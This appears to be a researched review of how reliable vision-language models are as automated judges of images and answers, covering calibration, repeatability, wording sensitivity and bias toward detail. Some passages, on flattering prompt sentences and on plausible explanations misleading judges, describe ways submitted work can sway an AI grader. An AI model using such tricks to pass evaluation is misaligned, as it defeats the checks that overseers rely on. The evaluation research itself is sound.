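| InfographicsVQA | infographics | 0.411 | 3.50 | 0.286 |

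A chart answer that LLaVA-Critic scores 4 could have almost any human score. A developer who saw only the correlations would miss this, because charts have the
 highest correlation and so look like the task where the model's scores are most trustworthy. Kumar and colleagues rightly recommend comparing pairs on such tasks.

However, the gap is a poor summary. The judge did fairly well at both jobs on AesBench and badly at both on DiffusionDB, yet the two datasets have nearly the same gap. Because the paper puts both datasets in its aesthetics category, the DiffusionDB result also shows that a narrow range on AesBench is weak evidence about aesthetic judgement in general.

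A judge can also have a positive gap without any unusual failure. If scores follow bell curves, a judge with correlation *r* shrinks the range to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of what it would be with no judge. A correlation of 0.507 therefore narrows the range by just 14%, and halving it takes a correlation of 0.87. On a task where the range without a judge fills the whole scale, an ordinary judge with a correlation of 0.5 would have a gap of about 0.37. The paper's title makes these judges sound better than they are, because they rank only moderately well, and ranking at that level leaves single scores nearly useless.

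The width also depends on how much the human scores vary. If people gave almost every answer in a dataset a 3, 4 or 5, a range two points wide would cover almost all the scores, however poor the judge was. This may have happened with WIT, where the ranges are narrow and the correlation is poor. It could also help explain why the same datasets were hard for three different judges.

### Better labels or easier items?

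Kumar and colleagues repeated the test on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions with scores averaged over at least three people. LLaVA-Critic's average width fell from 3.05 to 0.68 points, its correlation rose to 0.906, and it gave the same score as people for 80.9% of captions. They attribute the difference to Polaris's well-defined task and more reliable human scores.

Better human scores must explain part of the reduction in width. A range has to allow for random errors in the human score it predicts, so even a perfect judge would need a wide range for an erratic annotator. Averaging three independent annotators divides the size of those errors by $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, but the ranges narrowed 4.5-fold. Averaging alone would take about 20 annotators per caption to narrow them that much.

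The task is the other obvious difference, and it can have a large effect by itself. In one of Sheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini judged summaries that three people had rated on four criteria. The average width was 0.69 points for consistency with the source text and 2.62 for coherence. The summaries, annotators and judge were the same for both, so the criterion alone nearly quadrupled the width.

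The captions themselves are a further difference. LLaVA-Critic matched the human label on 99.6% of the captions with the lowest label and on no more than 64.2% of those with any other label. Its overall match rate of 80.9% is therefore possible only if at least 47% of the captions had the lowest label. It also gave a 1 to 74.2% of the captions one step better. The narrow ranges are due in large part to the very bad captions, which were easy to label, and a system that has already discarded its worst drafts would have none of these to score.

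Clean labels did not help every judge. On a sample of 924 captions, Phi-4 had a correlation of 0.128 and an average width of 3.60, worse than its result on the 14 mixed datasets. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that width depends mainly on the task and the annotation, because the choice of judge made a bigger difference on captions than the change of dataset did for LLaVA-Critic.

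### Do judges avoid the ends of the scale?

All three judges gave bad answers higher scores than people did and excellent answers lower ones. Kumar and colleagues describe this as compression toward the middle of the scale. If this compression is real, it matters for any pass mark, because it moves the scores of both good and bad work closer to the mark.

Part of the pattern would appear even with an unbiased judge. Suppose that a person's score is the true quality plus a random slip. The answers that this person rated 5 then include some that deserved a 4 and got lucky. A judge that saw the true quality would give some of those a 4, and its average for the group would come out below 5. At the bottom of the scale, the same thing happens in reverse. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If a share $\lambda$ of the variation in human scores reflects true quality and *m* is the average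 score, a perfect judge's average for answers with human score *H* is

$$m + \lambda(H - m)$$

The average human score on this benchmark is 3.4. In the next table, every column except the last shows the average of the judge's score minus the human score. The last column assumes that $\lambda$ is 0.6, which means that 40% of the variation in one person's scores is noise. The value 0.6 is a guess, because nobody rated these answers twice.

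| Human score | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini | Perfect judge, noisy person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | +1.98 | +0.89 | +0.96 |
| 2 | +1.21 | +1.13 | +0.43 | +0.56 |
| 3 | +0.79 | +0.34 | +0.23 | +0.16 |
| 4 | +0.10 | −0.35 | −0.15 | −0.24 |
| 5 | −0.74 | −1.04 | −0.87 | −0.64 |

Gemini's errors look much like those of the perfect judge, even though its correlation with the human scores is only 0.46. The table therefore cannot show that Gemini avoids the ends of the scale. Gemini used them more often than people did, giving a 1 or a 5 to about 62% of the answers, compared with 34% for people. If the answers are grouped by Gemini's scores instead, people appear to avoid the extremes, since the average human score was about 2.4 where Gemini gave a 1 and about 4.0 where it gave a 5.

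For LLaVA-Critic and Phi-4, the errors on bad answers are roughly twice what this amount of noise would produce, so those judges probably overrate bad work. Phi-4 gave a 4 to about a third of the answers that people rated 1. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) warns that treating one person's rating as the correct answer can make a judge look better or worse than it is, and that warning applies here.

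Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, ran a better test because they included a control. They used drawings from a dementia screening test in which older people draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinical scores run from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). They chose 597 drawings, with almost equal numbers at each score, and gave them to four commercial models along with the scoring rules. As a control, they trained conventional image classifiers on other drawings with human scores of the same kind. Noise in the human scores should affect both the classifiers and the commercial models.

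GPT-5 scored 34.0% of the drawings too close to the middle of the scale, and the best classifier, used as a control, did so for 25.6%. Some of this apparent compression is unavoidable, since any wrong score for a drawing that deserves a 0 must be too high. The gap of about eight percentage points is therefore better evidence than the full 34.0% that GPT-5 itself tends to score toward the middle.

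At the top of the scale, GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 drawings that deserved one, and to 26 of the 100 that deserved a 4. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can award top scores but is reluctant to. A simpler reading is that it could not tell a 4 from a 5, since reluctance would explain why it gave so few 5s but not why it gave more of them to drawings that deserved a 4.

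When the team put 30 scored examples in the prompt, GPT-5 recognised 52% of the drawings that deserved a 5, up from 22%, and 41% of those that deserved a 0, up from 35%. The team also removed every clinical term from the prompt to test whether medical caution caused the compression. The scores got worse and were still compressed.

Despite this, GPT-5 scored the clocks quite well. It came within one point of the human score for 92% of them, whereas giving every clock the same score would have achieved only about 50%, because the sample was evenly spread. GPT-5 did much better than the judges on Chen and colleagues' benchmark, which barely beat a constant score. The clock test also used a stronger model, a narrower task, and scores with more concrete meanings. VLM judges can therefore score tolerably well when someone has defined what the numbers mean for that kind of picture.

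A pass mark does not transfer from one judge to another. Zhang and colleagues treated a score of 4 or 5 as healthy. GPT-5 passed 81% of the drawings that deserved to pass. The newer GPT-5.4 passed only 45% under the same rules, though its average error was similar (0.75 points against GPT-5's 0.67). Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 28%. A developer who upgraded from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 without changing the pass mark would reject most of the good drawings. The choice of judge also mattered in *GenPuzzle* (2026), where Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores for solutions to visual puzzles were significantly closer to human scores than those of GPT-5.5 or Qwen3-VL.

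### Training a model to use the scale

Small models can fail in a cruder way, by giving most images similar scores. In *Iterative Self-Improvement of Vision Language Models for Image Scoring and Self-Explanation*, Tanji and Yamasaki (2025) asked four small models to rate photographs from 0 to 9, on a scale defined so that each score should apply to about a tenth of the images. LLaVA-NeXT-7B mostly gave scores near the middle. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, gave every photograph in one dataset a 9 and wrote a flattering explanation to match.

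Although the model always wrote 9, the probabilities it assigned to the ten digits changed slightly with the quality of the photograph. Tanji and Yamasaki calculated correlations from these probabilities and found a rank correlation of 0.218 with human ratings. Kumar and colleagues' method uses the same kind of information when it takes all five probabilities instead of the written score.

The researchers then trained each model on its own explanations. For each photograph, they inserted the human score into the model's answer and let it write a justification, then did the same with a wrong score. They trained the model to prefer the version with the right score. In a second set of examples, they put the right score on both explanations, so the model also learned to prefer text that fitted the number. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set, merged the copies, and repeated the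 process with the improved model.

On the larger dataset, the rank correlation for LLaVA-NeXT-7B rose from 0.446 to 0.714 after one round and to 0.739 after four. The model that had always given a 9 improved from 0.218 to 0.590. Nearly all of the gain came in the first round, which introduced human scores into the training. The later rounds mostly made the explanations fit the scores better.

The title's "self-improvement" refers to the explanations, which people did not have to write. The scores came from people, so by this report's definition the models had an external reward throughout. The experiment shows that a small model can learn where people place photographs on a scale, but not that it can learn this from its own judgments alone.

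### Asking the judge how sure it is

A range requires human ratings. A simpler method would be to have the judge report its confidence in each score and ignore the low-confidence scores. Most research on such reported confidence uses questions with known answers, where it is easy to check whether the confidence is justified, so the results apply to grading only by analogy.

These studies use two measures. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

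Training can make a model's stated confidence look much better. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidence scores for its perception of the image and for its reasoning. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* on ten benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the training cut calibration error from 0.402 to 0.081 and raised AUROC from 0.561 to 0.768.

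Yang and colleagues then asked whether this confidence depended on the quality of the model's work. They planted a single mistake in an otherwise good solution, such as a wrong object count in the image description. These mistakes lowered the trained model's confidence by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The untrained model did slightly better, with a drop of 8.4 points. When the team hid the whole solution from the trained model, its confidence rose slightly.

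Expressions of doubt in a model's solutions also had little effect on its confidence. The team searched the solutions of a smaller, four-billion-parameter model for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" and measured confidence just before and after each one. Confidence moved by no more than two percentage points in 78.5% of cases in the untrained version. Larger changes were more common in the trained version, but they included increases as well as decreases.

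The trained model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the model learns how often it succeeds on questions of a given difficulty. That is useful for deciding which kinds of task to send to a person, but it would be much less useful in a revision loop, where the task stays the same across drafts and the judge has to detect when a particular verdict is wrong.

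An alternative to the stated number is the probability that the model gave to the words it wrote. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, used this measure with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to run on small devices. On 2,000 questions about photographs, the model's confidence was above 0.9 for every answer and averaged 0.999, but its accuracy was 55.6%. It was just as confident on a captioning task, where a lenient test counted 91% of its captions as correct. Its calibration error on that task was only 0.087, because constant high confidence is close to accuracy when most answers are correct.

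Erol points out that short answers may inflate these probabilities, since a one-word reply leaves little to be uncertain about. He also concludes that the confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong, but his evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because sorting answers into ten groups cannot reveal a difference between 0.9990 and 0.9999. Such small differences can matter. In Kumar and colleagues' test, Gemini put more than 99% of its probability on one score for 83% of the answers, and its probabilities still produced the narrowest ranges of the three judges.

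Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared both kinds of confidence on the same answers. A two-billion-parameter model identified the food in 100 photographs, in their original form and in 18 damaged versions. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. On photographs with heavy glare, where it made about 13 mistakes, the AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for word probability. The figures for undamaged photographs mean very little, because the model made only one mistake on them.

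In severe darkness, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but the model's stated confidence fell by only about three percentage points and its word probability by about six. Ferdous recommends checking the quality of the image before the model receives it, which ordinary software can do.

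## How much do scores move when nothing relevant has changed?

A judge that gives a draft 4 out of 5 may give the same draft a 3 the next time. In a revision loop, this looks the same as a real change in quality. Scores can move because the model's output is partly random, because the instructions are worded differently, or because the prompt contains irrelevant information.

### The same input, scored again

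A language model usually draws each word at random from a list of candidates, favouring the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable word, and repeated runs give nearly identical answers.

In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how often verdicts change at the default temperature of 1. They took ten scenes with a very wide range of brightness and rendered each with seven programs that compress this range for an ordinary screen, which gave 21 pairs of images per scene and 210 in all. Six models each judged every pair three times, saying which image had more contrast, which was more colourful and which was better overall.

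Twenty people had already compared the same renderings in a dark room on a calibrated display. The team used both sets of judgments to rank the seven programs. In the table, "changed" is the share of pairs on which two runs of the same model disagreed, and "people" is the rank correlation between the model's ranking and the human one.

| Model | Contrast: changed | Contrast: people | Colourfulness: changed | Colourfulness: people | Overall: changed | Overall: people |
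|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.9% | 0.54 | 1.0% | 0.93 | 1.3% | 0.54–0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 0.79 | 6.0% | 0.11 | 10.5% | 0.54–0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.4% | 0.75 | 8.9% | 0.77 | 7.6% | 0.86 |
| Grok-4.1 | 6.7% | 0.54 | 7.3% | 0.43 | 8.3% | 0.54–0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.5% | 0.86 | 2.9% | 0.93 | 6.4% | 0.54–0.64 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 17.8% | 0.14 | 14.9% | 0.89 | 13.0% | 0.54–0.64 |

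The share of pairs on which the three runs did not all agree is 1.5 times as large. For overall quality, that is 33 of the 210 pairs for Gemini and 4 for Claude. Mehmood and colleagues found that verdicts tended to change when the two images were hard to tell apart, as successive drafts often are.

Repeatability was a poor guide to agreement with people. Claude's contrast verdicts hardly ever changed, but its ranking correlated at only 0.54 with the observers' ranking. InternVL's colourfulness verdicts changed about 15% of the time, yet its correlation was 0.89. Each ranking combines 630 verdicts, so random reversals largely cancel out. The correlations are uncertain, because with only seven programs the difference between 0.54 and 0.86 could easily be chance. The study gives no repeat rate for its human observers, so it doesn't show whether people would have changed their verdicts less often.

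Replacing the judge with a different model had a much larger effect than rerunning the same one. When judging overall quality, two different models picked different images in 19% to 65% of pairs.

Pointwise scores can vary more than a choice between two images. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of video generators, ran its judge twice on 300 videos, scoring up to 16 aspects of each from 1 to 5. Individual scores differed by an average of 0.44 points between the runs, and their rank correlation was 0.74. However, the overall averages were nearly identical, and the two rankings of the six generators had a correlation of 0.943, which means that only two neighbours swapped places.

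A loop that scores one draft at a time cannot average out errors over many videos. The root-mean-square difference between *WorldJen*'s two runs was 0.67 points, which implies that a single score has a standard deviation of about 0.47 around its long-run average. If the errors follow a bell curve, a video whose scores average 3.6 has roughly a one-in-five chance of reaching 4 on any one run. If a system with a pass mark of 4 makes three drafts that each average 3.6, it has a nearly even chance of passing at least one.

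Many papers report repeatability as the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items rather than between runs. Scores can have a high ICC and still change from run to run. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), three models marked exam answers five times. Their ICCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.87, but they repeated the exact mark on only 36% to 50% of the 291 criteria.

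Like agreement with people, the ICC depends on how much the items differ in quality. Suppose a judge has an ICC of 0.87 on a varied set of images. If the drafts in a revision loop vary half as much in quality, measured by standard deviation, the same amount of noise lowers the ICC to about 0.63.

Other results vary widely. Ye and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 between three runs of their 3D-scene judge, but on only six hand-picked cases. *SceneDesigner3D* (2026) reports small variations over three runs on 15 scenes. By contrast, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small text judges from OpenAI and attributed 44.7% of the variation in their single scores to noise.

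### The same judge, with different instructions

Hooshanfar, Kazerouni and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVAM*, tested one judge for repeatability and sensitivity to wording. Their system predicts which parts of an image will attract people's attention and explains why, for instance because a headline is large and bright. The judge, GPT-4.1, scores each explanation from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference explanation. It doesn't see the image, so this tests a text judge on a visual subject.

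The team wrote three versions of the judge's instructions with the same goal. One was the default, one penalized invented objects and wrong locations more heavily, and one focused on whether the two explanations meant the same thing. The rank correlations between scores from different versions were 0.81, 0.84 and 0.88. When the team ran the default version three times, the rank correlations between runs were 0.93 to 0.95, the intraclass correlation was 0.94, and individual scores moved by about 0.02.

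Hooshanfar and colleagues conclude that the judge is stable in both respects. Another of their measures, Kendall's tau, makes the remaining movement easier to picture. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two sets of scores put in opposite orders is

$$\frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

By this formula, rerunning the same instructions reversed the ranking in about 10% of pairs, and changing the instructions reversed it in 16% to 20%. In a system that picks the better of two drafts, the wording of the instructions would decide the outcome fairly often.

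Near-perfect repeatability can coexist with this sensitivity because a rerun keeps the wording fixed. Suppose that each score has three independent parts:

$$\text{score} = S + W + E$$

*S* is the score the judge would give the item under any wording, *W* is the adjustment that one particular wording produces for that item, and *E* is a chance error that is new in every run. A rerun changes only *E*, while new instructions change both *W* and *E*. If the variances add up to 1, the correlation between reruns is the variance of *S* plus that of *W*, and the correlation between wordings is the variance of *S* alone. In this test, the average correlation was about 0.94 between reruns and 0.84 between wordings. Treating these averages as ordinary correlations gives variances of 0.84 for *S*, 0.10 for *W* and 0.06 for *E*, so wording contributed more to the variation in scores than chance did.

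Averaging many runs under one wording removes *E* but not *W*. In this example, it would raise the correlation between two wordings from 0.84 to no more than 0.89. Averaging a single run from each of three wordings works better because it reduces both kinds of error. Two such averages, with no wordings in common, would correlate at about 0.94. Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge's scores look perfectly repeatable, but they still depend on the wording.

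*S* includes any mistake the judge makes under every wording, so it is not the same as quality. When 15 people rated 200 of the explanations, their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the judge's scores.

Hooshanfar and colleagues don't report whether the stricter instructions lowered the scores overall. The correlations can't show this, and it would matter for anyone using a fixed pass mark.

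Image judges may be more sensitive to wording than text judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measures how much scores vary across wordings and counts values up to 0.10 as consistent. Text judges generally stayed below 0.30, while image judges ranged from 0.16 to 1.32. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on text but not on images, so using a stronger model may not help.

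A test of wording should include a rerun of the original instructions, because some verdicts change even when the wording stays the same. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of text judges, found that repeating identical instructions produced about three quarters as much disagreement as switching to one new set of instructions, and four fifths as much as switching to another. Without the reruns, a developer would have overestimated the effect of the new wording several times over. In the test by Hooshanfar and colleagues, different wordings agreed with each other less than the reruns did, so variation between identical runs doesn't fully explain the differences.

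Stable verdicts alone don't show that a judge is tracking task quality, even if they stay the same when the wording changes. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) found that judges with apparently consistent verdicts could fail to tell a changed outcome from the original. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) found that a medical model's verdicts were about as stable with a blank placeholder as with the real image, so a stable verdict may not depend on the image.

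### A sentence about the hospital

A judge's prompt often contains more than the work and the rubric. A medical image, for example, may come with the hospital's name and the scanner's age. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026) tested whether such details change the score when the image stays the same.

In one study, researchers asked 16 open models to rate the technical quality of medical images, including chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal scans, from 1 to 5. They then added one sentence to the prompt. Some versions claimed that the image came from a world-class institution or from an old device. Others claimed that a famous expert or a medical student had taken it, or gave the doctor's race, either directly or through a name.

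Averaged over the models, the claim about a world-class institution raised scores by 17.15%, and the claim about an old device lowered them by 14.7%. The average score without these claims was about 3.3, so each claim moved it by roughly half a point. Ouaari and colleagues also degraded the images in seven ways, of which pixelation lowered scores the most, by 20.58%. The claim about an old device lowered scores about 70% as much as pixelating the image did. The written results do not report the effect of the doctor's race separately, so its size is unclear.

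The images in this part of the study were clean and the task was to rate the image itself, so the age of the device should not have affected the scores. A careful human judge who was unsure about a blurry scan might reasonably take the equipment into account, since old devices do tend to produce worse images. A judge that adjusts its score for the equipment even when the image is clean also gives an advantage to anyone who can add a flattering sentence to the prompt.

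The most extreme result is hard to explain as reasonable inference. On one set of mammograms, InternVL-8B's scores rose by an average of 95.62% across all the added sentences. Those sentences included the ones about the old device and the medical student, so flattery alone cannot explain the increase. The model may have reacted more to the presence of an extra sentence than to its meaning. Adding a neutral sentence, such as one stating the day of the week, would have tested this, but the study didn't include one.

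### A picture that the judge should ignore

Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, separate the presence of irrelevant material from its content. Their test, MIST (the Misleading-Image Stress Test), consists of 200 English sentences, each containing a phrase that can be figurative or literal, such as "kick the bucket" (to die). The judge classifies how the sentence uses the phrase with one of four labels: fully figurative, figurative with some link to the literal meaning, both at once, or fully literal.

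The judge labels each sentence on its own, then with an aligned image that shows the meaning used in the sentence, and then with a misleading image that shows the other meaning. Its instructions are to ignore the image, so the label should be the same all three times.

Omar and colleagues tested 13 models with four styles of prompt. The models always gave their most probable label, so random sampling cannot explain the changes. As a control, the team kept the image and deleted only the paragraph telling the judge to ignore the image. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed for two commercial models, the least stable model, and the average across all 13.

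| Judge | Adding an aligned image | Adding a misleading image | Deleting the instruction to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.9 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.2 | 39.6 | 29.3 |
| Average of all 13 | 20.5 | 19.4 | 11.6 |

Adding an image changed more labels than deleting the instruction did for every judge, though the difference was only about two percentage points for GPT-5.2. The newer commercial models were much steadier than the small, older Qwen model.

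Contrary to the team's expectation, misleading images did not pull the labels toward the meaning they showed. The two images led to different labels in 17.1% of cases, and only 37% of those differences were toward the misleading image's meaning. The labels seem to have shifted because an image was present, whatever it showed. But both images related to the phrase, so MIST doesn't show how an unrelated image would affect the labels.

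Most of the changes were between neighbouring labels. Among the seven judges that came closest to matching human annotators, 71% of the label changes between the two images were from one figurative label to another or from one literal label to another. People also find these fine distinctions hard, and all three human annotators gave the same label for only 59.5% of the sentences.

The judges' overall accuracy, measured against the annotators' majority label, barely changed. It was 54.4% with no image, 53.7% with an aligned image and 54.7% with a misleading one. A fifth of the labels could change with little effect on accuracy because about as many became correct as became incorrect. The next table shows how this can happen with 100 sentences, using counts invented to resemble the MIST results.

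| Label without the image | Label with the image | Sentences | Did the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 46 | no |
| right | wrong | 8 | yes |
| wrong | right | 8 | yes |
| wrong | wrong in a different way | 4 | yes |
| wrong | the same wrong label | 34 | no |

The judge is right on 54 sentences (46 + 8) both with and without the image, but they are not the same 54, and 20 labels change. Omar and colleagues describe every change as an error, but a change proves only that at least one of the two labels is wrong, and the wrong one may be the earlier label.

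A developer who checked only the accuracy would conclude that the image was harmless. A developer could also miss changes in an image judge's verdicts on individual drafts if its average agreement with people stayed constant. Combining several judges hides some of these changes. Under one style of prompt, the majority label from the 13 judges stayed the same for 179 of the 200 sentences when the team swapped one image for the other.

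MIST tests how vision-language models label sentences shown with a distracting picture. It shows that irrelevant material can change a model's verdict even when the model is told to ignore it. The 20% figure cannot be carried over to image scores, though, because MIST measures labels rather than scores, and the picture is the evidence when a model grades an image.

It also lacks a human baseline. No annotator saw the same phrase twice, so that nobody could guess the purpose of the test. The team therefore couldn't measure how often an image changes a person's label.

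### Do irrelevant pictures sway people too?

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on people and models. Both rated how easily a word brings an image to mind, from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy). "Apple" should score high and "fairness" low. The rating concerns the word, so a picture beside it should not change the score.

Fifty people each rated 100 words from a set of 500. Half of the words came with a blank white image and half with a photograph the team found by searching for the word. Five small open models rated the same words under both conditions. The team compared the ratings with published norms, which are average ratings from an earlier group of people. In the table, the error is the root-mean-square difference from the norms. The last column shows how much the photograph raised the average rating when annotators considered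 it unrelated to the word or misleading.

| Rater | Error with a blank image | Error with a photograph | Change in error for hard-to-picture words | Rise in rating from an unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.15 | 1.20 | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| InternVL3 | 1.20 | 1.43 | +0.55 | +0.30 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 1.93 | 2.26 | +0.44 | +0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.42 | 1.76 | +0.70 | +0.44 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 2.03 | +1.08 | +0.83 |
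| Pixtral | 1.36 | 2.02 | +1.44 | +1.65 |

Seeing a photograph raised people's ratings by an average of 0.39 points across all the words, compared with 0.51 to 1.77 for the models. People's overall error hardly changed, while every model's error grew significantly more than theirs. For words that are easy to picture, the photographs made people and most of the models more accurate, so the models' error grew mainly on words that are hard to picture.

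The last column comes closest to testing the effect of irrelevant context. An unrelated photograph left people's ratings almost unchanged. It raised the ratings of four models significantly more than people's, and those of the fifth, InternVL3, also changed more than people's, but not significantly. This comparison covers only 75 words, and the three annotators agreed only moderately about which photographs were unrelated (kappa 0.40).

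With the photographs, some models' scores were further from the human norms, but their ranking of the words improved. Pixtral's rank correlation with the norms rose from 0.39 to 0.59, while its error grew by about half.

These results suggest that irrelevant pictures shift models' ratings more than people's, at least when small models rate words. The human comparison included no model as strong as GPT-5.2, whose scores changed about half as often as the average judge's in MIST. Newer models may therefore be closer to people, but neither study compares the two directly.

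Jiang and colleagues also tried telling Qwen2.5-VL that the image might be irrelevant, testing five wordings on the full set of about 2,100 words. With photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, the best wording reduced the average error on the seven-point scale by 0.22 points, while the worst increased it by 0.11. In a related task, the model rated how concrete each word was, and all five wordings made its ratings slightly worse overall. They improved the ratings of abstract words but worsened those of concrete words, because the photographs had been useful for concrete words and the advice led the model to rely on them less.

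## Is the judge scoring the picture or the text around it?

In MIST, pictures that the judge should have ignored changed its verdicts. A judge can also have the opposite problem and give a verdict that hardly depends on the picture it is supposed to grade.

A judge can score the text instead of the picture because the text often suggests what score to give. Suppose the question is "What is this park called?" One answer gives a name and says it is carved on the bench, while the other says no name is visible. The first sounds more helpful to anyone who hasn't seen the photograph. Image generators usually draw roughly what the prompt describes, so a judge that read only the prompt and always gave 4 out of 5 would often be close. Telling a judge what a robot was meant to do may likewise make it more likely to score the task as done.

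### Taking the picture away

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested this by deleting the image. Their judges chose the better of two written answers to a question about a picture, first with the picture and then without it. The Image Reliance Score (IRS) is the difference in how often the judge picks the answer that people preferred:

$$\text{IRS} = \text{accuracy with the image} - \text{accuracy without the image}$$

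In an invented example, a judge compares 100 pairs of answers. It agrees with people on 66 pairs when it has the pictures and on 64 when it doesn't, so its IRS is 2 percentage points.

The real scores were about this low. On the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o was right 66.45% of the time with the image and 65.46% without it, which gives an IRS of 0.99 points. The other five models had an IRS between −1.01 and 2.89. On VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 pairs chosen to be difficult, the six models' IRS ranged from 1.88 to 4.02.

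Zou and colleagues describe the judges as nearly blind to images, but the IRS can't show this because it measures only a net gain. In the invented example, the IRS would also be 2 if the pictures had corrected 14 verdicts and made 12 others wrong. A low IRS therefore shows that the pictures did little to improve the verdicts overall, though they may still have influenced them.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to comparisons of generated images. If two images come from the same prompt, a judge that can't see them can only guess which is better, so any judge that did better than chance with the pictures would have a sizeable IRS. For generated images, the risk that the judge is scoring the text is greater with pointwise scores, because the judge can produce a plausible number from the prompt alone.

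### A preference for detail

Zou and colleagues then found that the judges relied mostly on the amount of detail instead. They call an answer informative if it goes beyond a minimal reply by adding facts, context or examples. GPT-4o chose the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image and with instructions to ignore correctness. In samples of 100 pairs from each benchmark, people made the same choice 91% and 94% of the time.

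The pairs fall into two groups: those where people preferred the more informative answer and those where they preferred the less informative one. The team assumes that people usually chose the less informative answer because the more detailed one was wrong. Informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, so its bias was 59.0 percentage points. The bias was 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29.5 for Phi-4, the least biased model.

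These figures make GPT-4o's overall accuracy look much less impressive. People preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of the pairs, so a program that always chose that answer without seeing the pictures would be right slightly more often than GPT-4o was with them. If the two groups were equal in size, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 56%.

The judges sometimes chose a wrong answer even though the same model could answer correctly when asked directly. In the park example, the judge chose the answer with the invented name, but when the team put the question to the model directly, it replied that the picture showed no name. Zou and colleagues give several such cases but do not count how often they occur.

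Length explains part of the bias, because detailed answers tend to be longer. To control for length, the team had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer without adding information, and kept only pairs that differed by no more than five words. The judge's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. Some of the remaining bias may come from the judge scoring padded text lower, since the padded answer was usually the less informative one.

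The picture had some effect. The IRS was higher on the pairs where detail was misleading, and removing the picture increased the bias by up to 18.6 points.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

One possible remedy is to have the judge answer the question itself and use its answer as a reference. For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on the misleading pairs from 26.3% to 31.8% but lowered it on the other pairs from 85.3% to 80.7%. The judge began to reject true details because its own short answer did not mention them.

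Zou and colleagues propose a method called BIRCH to avoid this problem. It has three steps:

1. Correct the candidates. The judge checks each answer against the image and fixes or removes unsupported claims. If an answer mentions a "Boeing 747", for example, the judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the picture doesn't confirm the model.
2. Merge them. The judge combines the corrected answers into one text, called the anchor, which covers every detail that either candidate raised.
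3. Compare. The judge reads the original answers beside the anchor and picks the better one.

With BIRCH, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, and its bias fell from 59.0 to 44.8 points. It improved on both groups of pairs. The other seven models gained between about 2.6 and 9.8 points. Gains were generally smaller for models with weaker vision, which are worse at correcting the answers. The extra step roughly doubled the running time of the one model the team timed, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds per pair.

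Much of the bias remains even with BIRCH. GPT-4o was right on only 45.3% of the misleading pairs, which is worse than chance. In one failure, the judge copied a figure of 5.2 million into the anchor when the correct figure was 5,200 million. In another, the anchor was correct but the judge still preferred the more detailed answer. The accuracy figures also depend partly on the team's own judgment, because the researchers corrected human labels they considered mistaken before running the tests.

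### The same answer with an explanation

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges, including models newer than GPT-4o such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only whether the answer came with an explanation. This resembles a self-assessing system, where an agent may submit its work with an explanation of why it is good.

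The main test used 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. Without explanations, the judges rejected an average of 42.4% of the wrong answers. They rejected 29.7% when given a short, ordinary justification and 28.6% when given step-by-step reasoning. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques were no more effective than the ordinary justification.

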